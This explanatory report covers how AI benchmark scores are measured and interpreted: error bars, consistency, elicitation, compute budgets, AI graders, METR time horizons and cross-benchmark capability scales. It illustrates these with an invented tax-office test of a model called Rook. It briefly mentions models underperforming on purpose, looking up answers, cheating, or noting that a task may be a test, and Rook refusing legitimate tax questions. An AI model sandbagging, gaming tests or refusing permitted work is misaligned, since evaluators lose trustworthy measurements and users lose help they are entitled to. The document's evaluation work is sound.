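"Generalized" refers to the left-hand side, which keeps p between 0 and 1. "Mixed" means that the equation treats the systems' abilities as fixed unknown numbers and the items' difficulties as random draws from a population. A system with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 50% chance for an item of difficulty 1.4. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance of a correct answer over the population of items, including those that nobody has written.

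The method requires assumptions that a plain average does not. It assumes that item difficulties follow a distribution the analyst chooses, usually the normal one, and that repeated answers to an item are independent after accounting for ability and difficulty. The simple version also assumes that a harder item is equally harder for every system. If questions in Portuguese are harder for only some systems, the analyst has to add a term for that. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and that a failed check can reveal a fault in the benchmark.

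Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). When the equation suited the data, the approach gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as averaging, with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A real lead on the GPQA-Diamond questions may therefore not be evidence of a lead on science questions in general.

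The equation also gives a difficulty for each item. Chemistry questions were the hardest in GPQA-Diamond for these models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the split between the variances is worth reporting. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, and the table questions differed more from one another, whereas more of the variation on the arguments came from models giving different answers to the same question.

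The UK AI Security Institute uses a closely related method. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fit similar equations with more layers, in which runs belong to items, items to subdomains such as a particular coding test, and subdomains to domains such as coding. The approach is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a prior (a distribution over what is plausible before the test) and updates it with the data. The main benefit is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group also uses results from the others. Suppose an agent solves 6 of 10 tasks in one area of hacking and about 30% in all the others. If the results elsewhere count as 20 tasks with 6 successes, the pooled estimate for the first area is (6 + 6) / (10 + 20) = 40%. Luettgau and colleagues say that this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which is useful when a single agent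 task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

A Bayesian result also suits decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety rule that applies once a model scores above 25% on a benchmark, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. An agent that solves 8 of 30 tasks scores 26.7%, which is above the threshold. But if all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the agent's true rate exceeds 25% is only about 63%. A developer can decide in advance how high that probability has to be before adding safeguards.

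Luettgau and colleagues rate HiBayES as harder to implement than conventional tests, and the analyst also has to check that the calculation has settled on a stable answer. The method also leaves more room for judgement. In small tests, the prior and the pooling can strongly affect the result, as they did when they changed 60% to 40%, and two teams with different priors could report different results from the same data. HiBayES is therefore most useful for expensive agent tests with several layers. For one model on a few dozen independent questions, a Wilson interval is simpler and about as good.

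### What no error bar covers

All these methods assume that the items are a random sample of the population the score is supposed to describe. Miller calls this population hypothetical and unseen, and benchmark makers rarely draw items from a real one. If the shop copied its 200 requests from its help page, the margin of 5.7 points applies only to requests like those.

Error bars also don't account for mistakes in the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, in a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert questions, 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%, and repeating the test would only narrow the error bars around that wrong score. Contamination and differences in how laboratories set up a test can also shift a score without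 widening its error bars.

The most serious error that the interval leaves out is measuring the wrong construct. With a million requests, the interval around the shop's average score would shrink to almost nothing, but the score would still reflect policy information more than robustness. A narrow interval can even do harm here by making the number look trustworthy.

### Consistency as a quantity of its own

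Variation between runs can matter as much as accuracy to people who depend on a system, so it is more than a nuisance to average away. Imagine two agents that each complete 70% of their tasks. One always fails the same 30%, and the other has a 30% chance of failing any task on any attempt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that only predictable failures, like the first agent's, allow a targeted fix. It urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of its draft guidance on benchmark testing, which currently treats the number of runs as an optional setting.

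*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that comment, defines outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. The index is 1 if each task has the same outcome in every run, and 0 if the agent completes each task in half its runs. It equals 1 − 4 × (run variance), so Wren's consistency is 0.80. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, and the one with random failures scores 0.16.

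The index overstates consistency when there are few runs. A single run of each task always gives a perfect 1, and with five runs Wren would score about 0.84 on average. The index also depends somewhat on accuracy, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can't have a true consistency below 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, running each five times. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, from τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, to isolate other causes of variation such as the load on the servers.

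Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues also scored each agent's overall reliability by combining its consistency, its robustness to rewording and technical faults, and its ability to predict its own success. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

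Google's November 2026 benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tests for inconsistency on much easier questions. It has 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family on the strict measure only if it gets all the variants right in repeated attempts. On the lenient measure, one success in four attempts is enough.

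Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of single answers right and scored 100% on the lenient measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Part of the drop is expected, because any all-or-nothing score will be lower than the single-answer score. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The perfect lenient scores are more informative, because they show that the best models sometimes failed at things they could do. Such lapses add up in automated work, where a chain of 23 steps at 97% per step fails more often than it succeeds unless something catches the errors.

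The benchmark treats the four variants in a family as one cluster. Its confidence intervals come from resampling whole families 10,000 times, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). With 136 families, a strict score of 85.8% for a single model would have a margin of about 6 points either way. The selection of questions is a larger concern, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. The scores therefore describe easy questions that some model had already failed, and the failure rate on easy questions in general is probably much lower.

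## Testing what a model can do

Error bars are calculated with much of the test held fixed, including the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the marking. Evaluators choose all of these, and different choices can change a score by more than the error bar.

Two guides cover these choices for automated tests, in which software marks the answers. One is NIST AI 800-2, which describes nine voluntary practices, from defining an objective to reporting the results. NIST asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026 in its 30 January notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is probably still a draft, since NIST listed no final version among its AI centre's updates in early December.

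The other guide, *Best Practice*, is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. The guide builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network, announced the guide in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

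### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tax office wants to know whether an AI model called Rook could answer questions from self-employed people on its website. (Rook and its figures are invented.) It hires an evaluator, who first writes down the decision the test should inform and the ability it should measure, which here is working out a person's tax from a description of their year. The evaluator also notes what the test leaves out, such as company tax, and plans to measure knowledge of the rules separately from arithmetic, because a calculator would help only with the arithmetic. The network recommends getting the plan approved before the evaluator receives the model, which makes it harder to change what the test measures after seeing the results.

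The evaluator then looks for a benchmark and finds two. One is a multiple-choice accountancy exam on which every recent model scores above 95%. It is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. The other has 300 worked cases, on which trained advisers average 82%. These cases are closer to the job, and the office can compare Rook's score with the advisers'. Before choosing them, the evaluator reads some of the cases, checks that 300 are enough to detect a difference that matters, and considers whether they may have been in Rook's training data.

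The next step is to set the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The same marking rules should apply to every model. Whether every model should also get the same prompt depends on the objective, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. The evaluator records whether Rook's safeguards are on and which company is running it, since some providers save money by running a model at lower numerical precision or limiting how much text it can read at once.

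Elicitation means getting the model to show what it can do. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that tell the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a Python interpreter, and choosing the best of several answers. They also include scaffolds, which are software that guides the model through steps such as drafting and revising. AISI cites research in which such techniques gave the same improvement in performance as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

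Elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and luck moves each one's score by about 4 points, independently of the others. The highest-scoring prompt will typically look 7 or 8 points better than it is. The network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It says that using the same items for tuning and reporting is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

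Splitting the cases makes the final score less precise, though. If the evaluator keeps 85 of the 300 cases for the final score, a result of 75% has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 5 for all 300. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. With an expensive benchmark, I would tune on fewer items and keep more for the final score.

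The evaluator runs a few cases first to catch bugs, then the whole set, and keeps complete logs. Rook gets 56 of the 85 cases right, or 66%. The evaluator then reads the transcripts of the 29 failures. In eight, Rook gave the right amount with a currency sign that the scoring program rejected. In three, it refused because it treated a question about cash income as a request to help with tax evasion. Fixing the scoring program raises the score to 75%. The refusals still count as failures, because taxpayers would get them too. Transcripts can also show that a model looked up the answers or wrote that the task might be a test.

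The last step is to combine repeated attempts into a score. Suppose Rook has a 60% chance of getting a particular case right on each attempt, and makes five attempts:

| What counts as success | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt chosen at random is right | 60% |
| At least one of the five is right (called pass@5) | 99% |
| Most of the five are right | 68% |
| All five are right | 8% |

The evaluator has to choose the rule that fits the decision. A taxpayer who asks once has a 60% chance of a right answer, so the 99% figure would mislead the tax office.

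### Why the same model gets different scores

Each part of the protocol can hide or reveal a model's abilities. An unclear prompt may lead a model to solve the wrong problem, and a model without a calculator has to do long sums in text. A token budget limits how much the model can read and write during a task. When the budget runs out, the attempt scores zero even if the model was one step from the answer. Extra attempts give the model more chances to succeed.

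*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the effects of compute budgets and the number of attempts. The study tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), advanced maths (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and two kinds of programming work. The models had much larger budgets than usual, could replace earlier working with summaries, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct. In the rest, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

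| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
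| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so adding them would count the overlap twice. The large budget gains are also imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues give both a margin of 10 to 11 points, and their FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

The gains in programming are small partly because evaluators already start with large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the same research and reports a gain of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A claim about whether extra computing helps therefore means little unless it gives both the starting budget and the increased one.

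Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, although the model was not told which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The gains in the table are thus most useful to somebody who can check the answers, such as a programmer with a set of tests, and less useful to a patient asking about chest pain, who usually can't.

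Newer models also benefited more from large budgets than older ones. They solved more tasks, including harder ones, and solved them more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. Testing with a budget that was adequate for last year's models may therefore understate how much this year's models have improved.

### The best a model can do and what it usually does

A test of a model's best performance gives the model whatever helps it, while a test of its typical performance copies the conditions of ordinary use. Members of the international network agree that which to use depends on the objective, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

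The tax office might need to test both typical and best performance. To decide whether to put Rook on its website, it needs a test of typical performance, with questions as taxpayers write them, one attempt at each, and the tools the website would provide. But it may also worry that fraudsters will use Rook to write false tax returns that pass the office's automatic checks. A fraudster can rewrite the prompt for weeks, add tools and make thousands of attempts, and may need only one to succeed. To assess that risk, the office needs a test of best performance, which it could sensibly score by whether at least one attempt succeeds.

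Decisions about dangerous abilities generally require measuring a model's best performance. A developer deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards, or a government deciding how soon hospitals must strengthen their computer security, should assume that some users will try hard to get the most out of the model. Decisions about buying or relying on a system require measuring its typical performance, and also its worst performance if nobody will check its work. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

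A model's best performance depends on who is using it. AISI varies its elicitation to represent malicious users with different skills and computing resources. Scores at a small budget show what an amateur could do cheaply, and those at a large budget show what a well-funded group could do. The gap may shrink as computing gets cheaper.

### What a failed test shows

If Rook writes a false return that passes the checks, this shows that it is able to, unless the test was faulty or the success was a fluke. A failure has many more possible explanations. The prompt may have been poor, the budget too small or a tool broken, or Rook may have refused or underperformed on purpose.

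How much a failure should change the office's mind depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if Rook had it. Suppose the office starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that Rook has the ability. If a quick test would reveal it 40% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 37.5%:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and a thorough test would reveal that ability 95% of the time. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 5%. But nobody knows these detection rates, so evaluators have to justify their estimates by how much effort they put into testing.

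More attempts help to rule out bad luck. If Rook fails all five attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). After 200 failures, the limit is about 1.5%. However, 200 failures with a bad prompt are weak evidence of how Rook would do with a good one, so the evaluator should vary the set-up too. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, is a stronger method because it can overcome refusals and unfamiliar formats. If Rook still fails after that, it is less likely to have had the ability all along. A success would be harder to interpret, since the training may have taught Rook something new, but it would show what a fraudster with the same examples and access could achieve.

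AISI found that the computing an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and models completed it only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete it.

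It helps to check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the remaining growth as

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured here as the gain in percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring if the score kept rising at the same rate. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 41% with 10 million, the growth is 3.3 points. Growth below 1 point is treated as close to flat. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models examined were still above 1 point at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were lower limits on what the models could do. A flat curve is more informative, though it may only mean that this set-up has reached its limit and that better tools would raise the score again.

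A negative result also goes out of date. Elicitation can improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute, so AISI thinks it may help forecast what future models will do. If Rook succeeds only with weeks of expert help, a later model may succeed with a simple request. AISI is also working on predicting large-budget scores from cheaper runs, which would help evaluators who can't afford the full test, but it still lists this as an open question.

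*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Development would have to stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justification was inadequate. The first requirement seems right to me, but the second would be drastic because the paper also concludes that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified. A more modest rule would require developers who fail to elicit a capability to report how hard they tried. For example, the evaluator could write that Rook produced no return that passed the checks in 200 attempts of 10 million tokens each, after two weeks of work on prompts and tools. The tax office could then judge whether a fraudster would try harder.

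### Using another model as the grader

A short program can check an answer that is a sum of money, but it can't judge a letter explaining what to do about lost receipts. Evaluators often use another AI model to mark such answers. They give it the question, the answer and either a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "names the right form" and "gives the correct deadline". McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in this way for Humanity's Last Exam and for HealthBench, where doctors had written a rubric for each conversation.

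AI graders tend to favour longer answers, whichever of two answers comes first, and writing that resembles their own. An evaluator can check for these well-known biases by padding an answer with empty sentences, swapping the order of two answers, or adding a grader from another company. Grading errors can also hide improvement. If a grader can't tell a good medical answer from an excellent one, scores will stay flat however much the model improves, which is one possible reason for HealthBench's small budget gain.

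The network advises evaluators to compare the grader with people on a representative sample. Suppose tax experts mark 200 of Rook's letters and accept 160. The grader accepts 150 of those and 20 of the 40 that the experts rejected. Its verdicts match theirs on 170 letters, or 85%, compared with 80% for a grader that accepted every letter.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The experts accept 80% of the letters and the grader 85%, so if their marks were unrelated they would still agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the grader covers:

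(0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

Whether a kappa of 0.48 is acceptable depends partly on how well two experts agree with each other, since a grader can hardly match both if they often disagree. Kappa also doesn't distinguish between accepting bad letters and rejecting good ones. This grader accepts half of the bad letters, which matters more to a taxpayer than its rejection of ten good ones. Agreement depends on the task and the rubric as well as the grader, so a high kappa on another test doesn't remove the need to check agreement on this one.

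Evaluators can also use the experts' marks to correct the grader's, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the grader accepts 86% of another 2,000 letters. On the sample of 200, its acceptance rate was 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 81%. In the simplest version of the method, the standard error is about 2.8 points, the same as for the experts' 200 marks alone. This grader disagrees with the experts so often that its 2,000 extra marks barely improve the precision. If it had wrongly accepted only six letters and wrongly rejected two, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points. The method can save a lot of expert time, but only if the grader is already fairly accurate.

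### Does automation favour what is easy to score?

The tax office's 300 cases were a convenient benchmark because each has one correct amount. Taxpayers also need help with questions that have no single right answer, such as how to reconstruct a year of missing records. If evaluators keep choosing tests that a program can mark, they will learn much more about how well models calculate tax than about how well they handle these other questions. The network warns that automation can favour abilities that are easy for machines to score over those of real interest.

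One approach is to combine automated tests with other methods in layers. An automated test can serve as a baseline or a first screen, while people periodically review samples of the work. Red teaming, expert assessment and studies of real users can cover what the automated test leaves out. Automation can also help in the deeper layers. In work from Princeton University, a language model checked complete transcripts of simulated airline customer service against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

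I think layering answers the objection in principle, but it depends on somebody paying for the more expensive layers. The network doesn't say what evaluators with little money should do first. AISI reports that France's evaluation institute suggests starting with light tests and asking which results would change the decision. For the website, the tax office could begin with the 300 cases and drop Rook if it did badly, since at worst the office would miss out on a useful assistant. If Rook did well, advisers should still read a sample of its letters before the launch. Using a light test this way for fraud would be a mistake, because a low score there is weak evidence of safety and the office might never run the more thorough test.

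## Putting capabilities on a common scale

Rook scored 75% on the tax office's worked cases, and it would probably score above 95% on the accountancy exam that the evaluator rejected. The higher score would not mean Rook is better at accountancy than at tax, because the exam is easier. Tests also differ in the score a model can expect from guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions.

Each benchmark also covers only a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires a scale that covers a wider range than any single benchmark.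 One approach is to measure tasks by how long they take people, and another is to link many benchmarks statistically.

### What a human baseline adds

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The trained advisers scored 82%, a little above Rook's 75%. Keller and colleagues also ask how AI compares with people who use AI themselves. That comparison may be more useful to the tax office, but it requires a trial with people.

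A weak baseline can be more misleading than no baseline. Suppose the 82% average came from only five advisers, who scored 70, 76, 82, 88 and 94%. The margin of error for the average score of advisers in general is about 12 points, so the office can't tell whether Rook is worse than a typical adviser, although it does know that Rook scored higher than one of the five.

The people also need the right skills. If first-year students had taken the test and averaged 60%, someone could claim in a press release that Rook "beats humans" at tax. They could claim the same if the advisers had ten minutes per case and no software while Rook had a calculator and several million tokens. The conditions should be fair for the comparison the office wants to make, though they don't have to be identical. An adviser at work has a calculator and can look up the rules, so a comparison with advisers' normal work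 should allow both.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, uses human time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

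1. Collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The suite METR used for most of 2026 had 228, from about a second to more than 20 hours long.
2. Pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, it counts as a 2-hour task.
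3. Run the model on every task several times, check for cheating, and record each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of the task length lowers the left-hand side by β.

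Take a model with a 27-hour horizon and, for illustration, a slope of 0.6. At 80% success, p / (1 − p) is 4, which has a natural logarithm of 1.39. So log₂(h / t) must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31, and the task must be 2^2.31 = 4.96 times shorter than the horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 27 / 4.96, or about 5.4 hours.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
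| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |

With a slope of 1, the same 27-hour horizon would correspond to an 80% horizon of 10.3 hours. There is hardly enough data to tell which models have the steeper slope, though this would be useful to know. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about a particular model.

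The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, although it is often misread as how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the code would probably be faster.

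### The November 2026 results

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. The original paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, or a little more than a threefold increase per year.

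Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They are also improving at work that is hard to score, but from a lower level. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

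Measurement is getting harder partly because few tasks remain that models can't do. No task in the older suite was longer than 30 hours, and since May METR has labelled readings above 16 hours on it as unreliable. Near the top of the range, a few tasks and the shape of the curve largely determine the result. METR gives the strange example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, because the curve would have become steeper.

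Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Having four people each do a 27-hour task takes 108 hours of expert work, and some of those attempts will fail. When METR released the older suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that were at least 8 hours long, and it relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' results, with no new human study for each benchmark. This would cost less, but it would make the scale depend more on the models it is meant to measure.

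### Objections to the time horizon

Many people doubt that the tasks resemble real work, which often involves colleagues, unfamiliar goals and years of old code. METR accepts that horizons vary widely between kinds of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. In a later note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons in maths were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR replies that growth was exponential in other domains too, even where horizons were much shorter.

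*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside AI companies to challenge both the level and the growth of the horizons. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from a general capability index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios test the extrapolation more than METR's own measurements. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, METR's reply will be much weaker, because it depends on growth being similar elsewhere.

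The scoring may also favour AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that software could score all the original tasks, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on such tasks. METR largely agrees, and found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Developers can also train models on anything software can grade, so METR would have to build more realistic graded tasks than the AI companies do. The new judgement tasks partly address this, but they do not yet produce a horizon in hours.

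The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much better established than the 27-hour estimate, unless METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

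Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

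That makes it risky to extend the trend to task lengths nobody has timed. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about nine and a half months. METR says the meaning of a much longer horizon is unclear. A three-year horizon could mean that a model needs as much supervision as an employee, or none at all. A three-year project involves a manager's feedback and other people's work, and the task suite behind METR's original paper has no tasks of that kind.

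### Linking benchmarks together

Nguyen and Fithian treat the time horizon as a case of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. NIST's mixed model does much the same for AI systems and benchmark items.

Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks. Their equation is

log(score / (1 − score)) = slope of the benchmark × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)

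A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means the score rises quickly from near 0% to near 100% as capability grows, usually because the items are about equally hard.

If two benchmarks each have a slope of 2 and their difficulties are 1.0 and 2.5, a model that scores 80% on the easier one has a capability of 1.0 + 1.39/2 = 1.69, and a model that scores 80% on the harder one has a capability of 3.19. If the models swapped tests, the first would score 17% and the second 99%. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units per year, so the 1.5-unit gap between these two models equals nearly three years of progress.

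Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If Rook was tested only on the first and Wren only on the second, we can't tell from their scores which is better. But if Swift and several other models were tested on both, their results show how much harder the second test is. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because these do little to link the benchmarks.

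The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, as with degrees Celsius. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

To make these numbers easier to interpret, they fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives a horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. The fit also allows a rough check on the forecast. Adding 15 months of progress at 0.55 units per year to GPT-5's score gives a horizon of about 38 hours for November 2026. METR's 27 hours is reasonably close, given the wide errors and the change of tasks.

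### When one number fails

A single capability score works only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest. This is mostly true, with some exceptions. Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham in which it took two numbers to explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was general capability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and maths. A company that wants software to read scanned receipts should therefore check scores on image tests before the overall score.

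The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Maths and reasoning are probably overrepresented, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well enough on them to show at what level of capability scores rise.

Epoch AI, the research group behind most of this work, keeps a running version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The method Ho and colleagues use to detect an acceleration gave a false alarm 38% of the time on simulated data, so the index alone would be weak evidence of one. But the time horizon also grew faster in 2024, which makes a real acceleration more likely.

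### Why training compute is a poor substitute

Regulators would like a simpler measure than any of these. A big advantage of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for compute limits on the grounds that larger training runs were producing more capable and potentially more dangerous models. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

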